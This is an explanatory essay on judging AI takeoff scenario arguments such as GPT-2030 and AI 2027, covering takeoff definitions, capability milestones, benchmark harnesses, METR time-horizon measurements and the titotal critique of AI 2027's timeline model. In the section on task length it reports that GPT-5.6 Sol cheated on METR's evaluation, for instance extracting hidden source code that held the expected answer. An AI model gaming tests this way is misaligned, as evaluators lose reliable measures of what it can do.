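# How to evaluate arguments about AI takeoff that rest on hypothetical future models

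## What these arguments are and how they are built

Many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence begin with a model that nobody has built. The writer describes what the model can do, then reasons from those abilities to how fast AI will improve and how it will affect science, the economy or relations between states. For example, in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast the abilities of large language models in 2030 by extending trends in computing power, training data, benchmark scores and running speed. His hypothetical model, GPT-2030, was superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, thought about five times as fast as a person, and could run in enough copies to do more than a million years of human work. He argued that the effects of AI would not be small, whatever they turned out to be, and that people should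 start preparing for them.

GPT-2030 is a *stipulated model*, a future AI system whose abilities a writer assumes for the sake of the argument. Steinhardt gave reasons for his numbers, but he assumes these abilities when he discusses their consequences, so a reader who doubts them has to return to the earlier step where he estimated them. A *scenario argument* describes a possible course of events, usually involving a stipulated model, and draws a conclusion from it.

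*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario argument, is longer and more dramatic. It narrates the next few years at a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until they are far more capable than the people who built them.

### Takeoff, fast and slow

AI 2027 is about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long that takes, but people use the words on two different scales.

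The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured clock time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. On his scale, as *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, sets it out, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. His account of what sets the pace fits on one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

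Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Takeoff speeds up if the system's own effort raises optimization power faster than recalcitrance grows.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined in terms of economic growth. According to the research group AI Impacts, he counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past growth of the world economy.

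The two scales can give different results for the same events. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. As an invented example, suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year while the rest does not grow. Total output rises by about 1 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second, 82 percent in the third and 450 percent in the fourth. The AI part grows at a constant rate throughout, yet the first one-year doubling arrives with no four-year doubling before it, so Christiano's test counts the takeoff as fast.

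AI 2027 is hard to classify by takeoff speed. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote its text for general readers, puts its takeoff at about a year, which is "moderate" by Bostrom's definition. By Christiano's definition, the classification depends on how the economy grows next. Alexander mentions growth rates of 25 and 50 percent a year for a world with superintelligence, which would double output in about three years or a little under two. If output grew at such rates for four years without doubling in any single year, the takeoff would count as slow.

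Some of this disagreement arises because people are predicting different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when it affects society. They point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

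### Scenario, forecast, thought experiment, model

Some critics call AI 2027 science fiction, while AI 2027 describes itself as a forecast. It contains four different things, and the two descriptions often refer to different ones.

A *scenario* narrates a course of events, as AI 2027 does period by period from mid-2025. A *forecast* commits its author to what will happen, so events can show the author wrong. AI 2027 is also meant as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues state that predictive accuracy was their goal, and *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project also produced, calls AI 2027 a "descriptive forecast". Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that trying to predict what will really happen separates AI 2027 from fiction.

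In a *thought experiment*, someone imagines a situation and asks what would follow. Alexander's essay imagines superintelligences in a data centre and considers what they would need from the outside world. His answer is money, government support and factories. A *quantitative model* calculates results from assumptions, so the results change when the assumptions do. The modelling behind AI 2027 is in its supplements, which include forecasts of compute, timelines and takeoff speed. Alexander thinks that many readers missed the supplements, and that AI 2027 is only a "cool story" without them.

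A missed date counts against the forecast but not the thought experiment. A bad parameter undermines the model, and perhaps the date, but is little evidence about what superintelligences would want. Mixing forecast, model and thought experiment also causes misreadings. A story has to be set in some year, and readers can easily mistake that year for the central estimate. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later.

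The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played run-throughs of the events) and on comments from more than 100 people. They say that they were not trying to reach any particular ending, and the procedure fits that claim for the first one, the "race" ending. They wrote the "slowdown" ending later, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The race ending therefore records where their judgement led them step by step, while the slowdown ending shows what might have to change for things to go better. The procedure gives no reason to treat the two as equally likely.

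### The six links

A full scenario argument of this kind has six *links*, inferential steps that a reader can test separately.

- Specification fixes what the model can and cannot do. GPT-2030 is superhuman at mathematics but can work for only the equivalent of several human days before someone has to reset or steer it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-1 has a training budget of 4 × 10^27 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), 200 times that of GPT-4.
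- Dating says when the model arrives. Steinhardt picked the year 2030 and asked what abilities the trends would deliver by then. Kokotajlo and colleagues went roughly the other way, from superhuman AI to its most likely year.
- Labour turns the model into an amount of work. Steinhardt counted how many copies the training hardware could run. The coding agents of 2025 in AI 2027 function more like employees than assistants, and sometimes save their users hours or days.
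- Research progress is what that labour buys. Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to run machine-learning experiments and write them up while people chose the direction and judged the results. Alexander reasons that better algorithms account for about half of AI's recent scaling, so ten times as much algorithmic progress on unchanged hardware would mean five times as much progress overall.
- Feedback is the loop in which better models speed up the research that produces better models. Steinhardt left it out, and an early commenter objected that if GPT-2030 would hugely accelerate AI research then a GPT-2027 would already accelerate it a good deal, and the abilities of GPT-2030 would turn up before 2030. In AI 2027, on Alexander's account, small speed-ups compound until the AIs reach superintelligence.
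- Effects on the world come last. Steinhardt thought GPT-2030 could automate almost all mathematics research and would be a serious danger in cyberattacks and manipulation. The superintelligences of AI 2027 retool industry in about a year.

The two arguments depend on these links to very different degrees. Steinhardt's conclusion about GPT-2030 would stand without the feedback loop, since a million years of mathematical labour is a large effect whether or not it speeds up the next model. The takeoff in AI 2027 depends entirely on the loop.

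### What kind of claim comes out at the end

Scenario arguments reach four kinds of conclusion, often more than one from the same scenario. The weakest is that something is possible, such as a model with GPT-2030's abilities. A conditional conclusion is about what would follow if such a model existed, for instance that whoever owned GPT-2030 could produce several years' worth of mathematicians' output in a few days. A probable conclusion adds that the model is likely to come, as Steinhardt did when he called its main properties his median bet. The fourth kind is that people should act, for example by preparing now. Steinhardt's text has all four, and a reader can accept the conditional conclusion and reject the others.

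A classification of AI predictions from well before either example helps here. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort them into four types:

- timelines and outcome predictions, which give dates for milestones ("an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000");
- scenarios, which hold that if certain conditions come about then certain outcomes will follow (a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run will cause mass unemployment);
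- plans, which hold that a particular method will reach a particular goal (scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI);
- issues and metastatements, which cover obstacles to AI and claims about the field as a whole.

Scenarios, on this scheme, are conditional predictions of the form "if A, then B", which are wrong only if A happens and B does not. If 2030 comes and no model resembles GPT-2030, Steinhardt's date was wrong, but we still won't know whether such a model would automate mathematics. Labs could also build something like GPT-2030 years early and find that it doesn't automate mathematics. Until A happens, people can judge the conditional only by looking at weaker models that meet part of the condition, or by examining the reasoning itself.

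To assess the reasoning, Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable falsifiable version of the claim, then looking for unstated assumptions. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. They found that his argument implicitly assumes that a real program on a real machine behaves like a logically omniscient formal system, when it could just as well resemble a human, who is not omniscient either. A person can dispute that assumption without settling whether AI is possible. The GPT-2030 argument has similar hidden assumptions, such as the premise that a word of model output accomplishes as much as a word of human thought, which Steinhardt himself flagged as doubtful.

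This treatment usually increases uncertainty, they note, because the argument no longer covers futures in which the exposed assumption is false. For example, they judged Steve Omohundro's "AI drives" paper, which argued that AI systems in general will have certain potentially dangerous behaviours, to be much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. That judgment moves the paper's claim from the strong end of the four conclusions to the weak end.

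### Why people write them anyway

These arguments appeal mainly because a concrete story exposes the step people disagree about. Alexander's essay gives a good example. Sceptics of fast takeoff say that compute limits how quickly AI can improve. AI 2027 replies that smarter researchers get more out of the same compute. The sceptics answer that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. Alexander responds that a researcher who thinks faster must gain something even on fixed hardware. He adds that when the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would go with many AI helpers and no extra compute, most said somewhat faster.

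These responses are weak evidence, because respondents were guessing about conditions they had presumably never worked under, and "somewhat" is compatible with takeoffs of very different lengths. But the argument has narrowed from whether the singularity is coming to how large a speed-up AI labour gives at fixed compute, which people can try to measure.

The AI Futures Project applies the same method to policy. It says many proposals for handling advanced AI prove unconvincing once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Sarma and colleagues borrow a more modest reason from defence planning, where planners prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are.

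Sceptics answer that every step can sound plausible while the whole does not. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full, since each detail is one more thing that has to happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly concede this, calling their task impossible and saying that they depict one of many possible futures.

AI 2027 supports its very fast automation with the example of the bomber factory that Ford built at Willow Run during the Second World War. Three years after the government asked for it, the factory was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money, government backing, capable managers and existing facilities. The argument is that superintelligences would have all of that and more talent, so they could do in one year what took Ford three. Alexander, a co-author, partly sides with the sceptics. He admits that he does not quite believe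 the argument and that he can object only on "vague heuristics".

Someone who finds each step likely but the conclusion incredible has some reason to think that at least one step is weaker than it looks, even if they can't say which. In this case, we can narrow it down. The wartime record supports three years, and the cut from three years to one depends entirely on how much faster a superintelligence could build than Ford did.

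## Specifying the hypothetical model

A reader needs to know what a writer means by "superintelligence" before asking whether one could build factories three times as fast as Ford did. Writers usually define a hypothetical model's ability by a benchmark score, the length of task it can complete, a comparison with human professionals, or what a company that owned it would choose to do.

### Benchmark scores

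Anyone with the test can check a benchmark score, but the score depends on more than the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and goals without instructions. Humans can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same OpenAI model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The gap comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features designed by OpenAI to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. With those features, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at a reasoning effort of "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the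 ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier case of the same effect, with the older model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's two scores are easy to mix up. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, the comparison that spread in the press put Astra's 99.9 percent next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but the 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness. TNW had published this comparison itself. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a very large gap.

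Both scores are correct. The higher one is appropriate for an argument about what OpenAI could do with Astra, because OpenAI would use its own features. Extending a trend from older models requires scores from a single harness. Even a score of 99.9 percent is weak evidence of ability outside the games, which have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

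### Length of task

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, often 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. This measure can be as unstable as a game score, though it seems closer to real work.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its suite also has only five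 tasks, out of 228, that take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reported.

How to count the cheating depends on what the argument is about. Copying the answer doesn't help a company that wants working software, but someone worried about hacking can learn a lot from it.

Even a reliable figure would describe performance on clear-cut tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He says this is partly because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, since a program has to be able to mark them right or wrong.

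The time horizon a scenario needs is also hard to specify. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they do not know what horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model because a single assumption about how the horizon grows could move that milestone from 2028 to 2049.

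### Comparison with professionals

Many definitions of AGI compare machines with human workers, but they differ over which workers and which work. OpenAI's charter, for instance, uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many count as "most". Other definitions differ on whether machines must match a typical worker or a top expert.

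These choices can move expert forecasts by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about machine intelligence and, separately, the full automation of labour. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task without help and 2116 for "all human occupations becoming fully automatable".

The 69-year gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task should be able to do every job too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but "automatable" seems to describe what machines could do rather than what employers have done. At least some of the gap probably comes from how the two questions were framed. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition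 stays the same.

The survey is better evidence for the direction of change than for the dates. Compared with the 2022 survey, the median date for machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, so a writer can cite the survey to show that researchers now expect both sooner. But the claim that experts expect AGI in 2047 relies on only one of the two questions.

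### What a company would choose

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the word AGI, because people define it so differently, and uses narrower milestones instead. Two of them are now defined by a choice that a company would make. Lifland and colleagues defined Automated Coder this way in August 2026, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Superhuman AI Researcher in November. The table compares these short definitions, and the 2025 one for Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, with the more detailed working definitions of December 2025. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

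| Milestone | Short wording | Working definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | The company leading in AI "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding" | Using 5 percent of a present-day AI project's compute, ACs alone would be as productive as the project's human coders without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company "would rather fire all their human researchers" and use only AI ones than employ the world's best researchers without AI | Using 1 percent of the compute, it has the research taste of a staff who are all as skilled as the project's top researcher; it must also qualify as an AC |
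| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95 percent of US remote jobs, though not necessarily all at once |

Under the AC wording, the company must choose between all humans and all AI, though a real company would keep both. The wording doesn't specify how good the AI is at any particular programming task, since a very large amount of adequate code might make up for some bad work. It also leaves out research taste, so a company with an AC might still depend on people to decide which experiments to run. The working definition limits what the AI costs to run, but the short wording does not.

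The meaning of SAR has changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined it as an AI that does the best human researcher's job "but faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies". Under the December 2025 definition, SAR has to match the best researchers but does not have to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. A SAR forecast made in early 2025 therefore refers to a level that is harder to reach than one made in late 2026. The human standard has also changed, from the project's own top researcher in the working definition to the best researchers in the world in the short wording.

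The November update describes TED-AI both as "AIs that can automate all white-collar work" and as AIs that are "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks". These descriptions are not equivalent, because an AI could beat the experts at nearly every task and still be unable to take over a job that includes one of the remaining tasks.

Four questions help to find the faults in descriptions like these.

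### Could observers agree that the level has arrived?

No company is likely to face the choice in the AC wording, so people would have to guess what a company would choose. The working definition is easier to test, because a company could give similar projects to programmers without AI and to AIs without programmers, then compare the results. But outsiders would learn the results only if the company published them.

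METR recently investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as its historical pace, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outside readers could not check it. Because the range is so wide, even two people with full access could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that fell inside it.

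### Are ability, speed, cost and copies possible together?

Each property of a hypothetical model can be plausible separately even if no model could have them all together. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* shows how ability can depend on cost. METR compared how much people and AI agents have to spend to get the same improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The AI models were more cost-effective than people only below a certain budget, which was between $0 and $3,300 depending on the model.

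The best of those models was as good as a human at speeding up training with a budget of $1,000, but not with one of $10,000. The numbers are rough, and newer models may do better. But a scenario that bases its model's ability on low-budget tasks and then assigns it high-budget ones combines two levels of ability that METR found to be different.

It is easy to make the same mistake with GPT-2030's speed and number of copies. Steinhardt thought the model could run at 125 times human speed, but only by giving up four-fifths of its total output. A scenario that assumes both full output and top speed would need five times as much hardware as he allowed for.

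### Does the definition already contain the conclusion?

By the 2025 definition, a SAR can "fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete". If someone argues that a SAR will arrive in 2027 and that AI research will therefore be fully automatable by then, the second claim only restates the first. Supporting it requires evidence that a SAR will arrive by then, and calling the hypothetical model a SAR doesn't provide any.

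The term "transformative AI" has the same problem. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive therefore assumes that AI will have large effects, so it can't support that claim.

AC has a milder version of the problem. If a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, it already values the AI's labour more than theirs, so the milestone's definition includes part of what the labour link should show. This shortens the rest of the argument but makes it harder to defend the claim that such a model will exist.

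The milestones are still useful for asking how long it would take to get from a SAR to superintelligence, because the definition of SAR does not answer that question. But an argument that AI will automate research should start from abilities that people can check separately, such as carrying out an experiment from a written plan. Evidence could then disprove the claim that a model with those abilities would replace the researchers.

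### Does a single level hide an uneven skill profile?

Sarma and colleagues describe a framework by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with serious deficits in areas such as long-term memory. If the areas count equally, a model that scores 100 percent in nine areas and zero in long-term memory has the same overall score as a model that scores 90 percent in every area. The first model would struggle to keep track of a year-long project, which the second might manage. Describing a scenario's model only as "90 percent of human level" therefore doesn't distinguish between them.

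Milestones such as SAR avoid this by requiring the AI to do the whole job, including the part it is worst at. But they barely constrain how good it is at its strongest skills. Some of those could be far beyond human level years before the AI reaches the milestone, and could have large effects by then.

Steinhardt warned readers to think of GPT-2030 as a "sped-up worker" with a possibly counterintuitive set of skills, not as a "sped-up human". Someone who confuses the two might take a research project that takes a person five years, divide by GPT-2030's top speedup of 125, and conclude that GPT-2030 would finish it in about 15 days.

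That calculation leaves out the human steering that GPT-2030 needs every few days' worth of work. Suppose that after each week's worth of work, a supervisor takes one day to read the results and decide what comes next. (Both numbers are invented.) Five years contain about 250 working weeks, so the supervisor needs about 250 working days, or roughly a year. The project goes about five times as fast as it would with a person, not 125 times. Doubling the model's speed would save only about a week.

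If other copies of GPT-2030 could do the supervising, the system would no longer need people to steer it every few days, and the argument would be about a more autonomous model than the one Steinhardt described. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* avoids the confusion by defining speed by how quickly work gets finished. Its superhuman coder must complete tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer needs, however fast it "thinks".

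### When a rough level is enough

No description of a future model will pass all of these tests perfectly. Defenders of scenario arguments can reply that a rough capability level is enough if the conclusion holds on every reasonable reading of it.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate how to check this. Depending on the scoring, METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 11.3, 71 or 270 hours. All three figures imply at least an even chance at a five-hour task, but only the two larger ones imply the same for a task that takes a 40-hour week. METR reasoned similarly. It trusted none of the three figures, but still concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

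The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for its AC forecasts. Lifland and colleagues set the level needed for AC in three ways, using time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI revenue. They found that all three gave similar arrival dates, and they call this a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. That assessment is fair, but all three feed into the same model of AI progress, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in the rest of that model.

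In the case of TED-AI, the reply fails for at least one popular conclusion, that office employment would collapse within months of its arrival. The working definition requires only that the AI be able to do any 10 percent of the jobs in question at one time, using half of the AI computing power in the United States. If computing needs grow in proportion, all of the country's AI computing power would cover about a fifth of the jobs. The working definition therefore does not imply the collapse, though the phrase "AIs that can automate all white-collar work" may seem to.

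## Extrapolating from today's systems to the hypothetical one

Describing a future model doesn't establish when it will arrive. Steinhardt distinguished two ways to estimate that. In *zeroth-order forecasting*, people start from the best current systems and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. In *first-order forecasting*, they measure how fast systems have been improving, extend that rate, and consider why it might slow down or speed up. Steinhardt thought zeroth-order forecasts underestimate progress in a field that moves as fast as machine learning, but he noted that they help a lot when people know the current systems well. For example, many people who were surprised by ChatGPT would have been less so if they had tried text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model released much earlier with a less friendly interface.

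First-order forecasts depend on the measured rate, which can be very uncertain. Steinhardt had two projections for the computing power that would be used to train GPT-2030, 4.7 × 10^28 and 2.3 × 10^27 floating-point operations. He took their geometric mean, about 10^28, which is 33,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The higher projection had a range from 5.1 × 10^26 to 3.0 × 10^30, a factor of almost 6,000.

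### From 12 hours to a month of work

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a 50 percent time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Suppose a scenario needs a model with a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.8 times (log2(13.9) ≈ 3.8).

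How long this takes depends on which part of the past data is used to estimate the rate. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Time saved if the required horizon falls by two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 197 days | 25 months | 10 months |
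| 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | 7 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | 5 months |

Counting from February 2026, the month-long model arrives in January 2027 on the fastest trend and around March 2028 on the slowest.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by a main author of the original time-horizon paper, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. That is one doubling, which moves the projected date by three to six months either way.

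METR's estimate of a model's time horizon can also, surprisingly, fall when the model passes more tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits a smooth curve to the success rate at each task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which moves that crossing towards longer tasks.

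The choice of tasks also affects the rate. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed some of the old ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which moves the projected date of the month-long model about four months earlier. Most of that change came from the new tasks rather than from improvement in the AI models.

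The forecast also depends on the level of capability that the scenario requires. In 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. This removed about 1.6 doublings (log2(3)), and the last column of the table shows how much time that saves. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update's other reasons for the change include METR's new task suite, results from newer models and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. The new date therefore partly reflects faster progress and partly a lower requirement, and someone who sees only the date can't tell how much each contributed.

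People can disagree about the level by far more than a factor of three. In AI 2027's original timeline model, Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland put it at ten years. These estimates differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take more than two years at 131 days per doubling.

The extrapolation is even longer if the scenario requires higher reliability. In METR's data, Opus 4.6 has an 80 percent time horizon of only a little over an hour. A model that completes month-long tasks 80 percent of the time is therefore about seven doublings away instead of 3.8. At 131 days per doubling, that takes about two and a half years instead of 16 months.

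### When each doubling is faster than the last

All of these calculations assume exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. A *superexponential* curve grows faster than that. In 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters each gave about 40 percent probability to an exponential curve and about 40 percent to a superexponential one in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then:

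months needed for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

They set T at 4.5 months. The first ten doublings take 29 months, the next ten take 10 months, and the infinitely many doublings after that take 5.5 months in total. The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. An exponential curve with the same T completes only ten doublings in 45 months.

The main argument for this kind of curve is that each increase in task length may require fewer new skills than the last. The forecasters suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. They were guessing about tasks that no model could do at the time.

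METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fit the early data on time horizons, from models between 2019 and March 2025, much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date.

A year later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of ability. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its four measures were:

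- the Epoch Capabilities Index, its own general measure of AI ability;
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

The simplest curve was a straight line, which on a logarithmic scale means ordinary exponential growth. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and one for all others. A third allowed one break in the line. The remaining five bent upwards by different amounts, and the steepest was a hyperbola.

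Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the record and measured how well it predicted later results. It then added one more result to the early part and repeated this. This is a better test than checking how closely a curve matches the data it was fitted to, because a flexible curve can fit almost any data. Epoch judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and the pair of lines fit them best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, the exception, a single straight line fit best. Epoch suggests this is because labs have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The measures that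 accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs can train on them directly.

This is good evidence that progress sped up, but it gives little support to AI 2027's curve in particular. Two straight lines describe a single jump to a faster, steady rate, not doubling times that keep getting shorter. Several upward-bending curves also did well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate. The winning curve also has a limitation that matters for any scenario, because nobody could have drawn its line for reasoning models at the start of 2024, before OpenAI released one.

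### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timelines

In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of AI 2027's timeline model after reading its code and documentation. Titotal argued that the forecasters had little reason to choose their particular superexponential curve. To show this, titotal fitted that curve and a rival to METR's data. Both curves had three adjustable numbers, grew faster than exponentially, and fit the data about equally well. But by 2030, the AI 2027 curve had reached an infinite time horizon, while the rival had reached a horizon of only a few months.

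The starting point also has almost no effect on this curve, which goes to infinity after T / 0.1 months whatever today's time horizon is. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Growing from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each.

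titotal found problems with the fit to past data too. After the forecasters added an allowance for AI speeding up research, their median superexponential curve did not match METR's past results, and their "exponential" curve, which had become superexponential as well, matched only loosely. A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as AI 2027's prediction had not come from the model at all. In the method that the forecasters preferred, the documentation described fitting a curve to scores on a benchmark called RE-Bench, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

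Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and they awarded a $500 bounty. They agreed to correct the graph and to explain that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment. They also dropped their argument that shrinking delays between training and release supported superexponential growth, after titotal showed that these delays would, if anything, suggest slower growth.

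The forecasters kept the curve. Lifland argued that a forecast of this kind has to include important factors even where data are missing, and that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal replied that, on the median settings, the time horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump when computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time.

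Lifland had already released a revised version of the model when the critique appeared. In it, he treated the 10 percent figure as uncertain and moved his median for a superhuman coder about two years later, to 2030 under his preferred method. The revised model still gave a roughly 25 to 40 percent probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He added that people who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model should put that probability above 10 percent.

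Later results favour titotal on the choice of curve. With Jurkovic's median settings, the superexponential curve reached an 80 percent time horizon of a month and a half in mid-2026, whereas Opus 4.6 was at a little over an hour in February 2026. But the critique doesn't rule out early dates. titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about the data, and they put superhuman coders anywhere from 2026 to never. A steady continuation of the 2024–25 rate reached Jurkovic's level in mid-2027.

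### A check on the story

A commenter named Habryka defended the timeline model on different grounds. In his view, the AI 2027 team had broader arguments that AI might soon matter a great deal and wrote down a story that seemed to follow from them. He thought the team used the model to check that the story didn't contradict reasonable assumptions, not to produce its dates.

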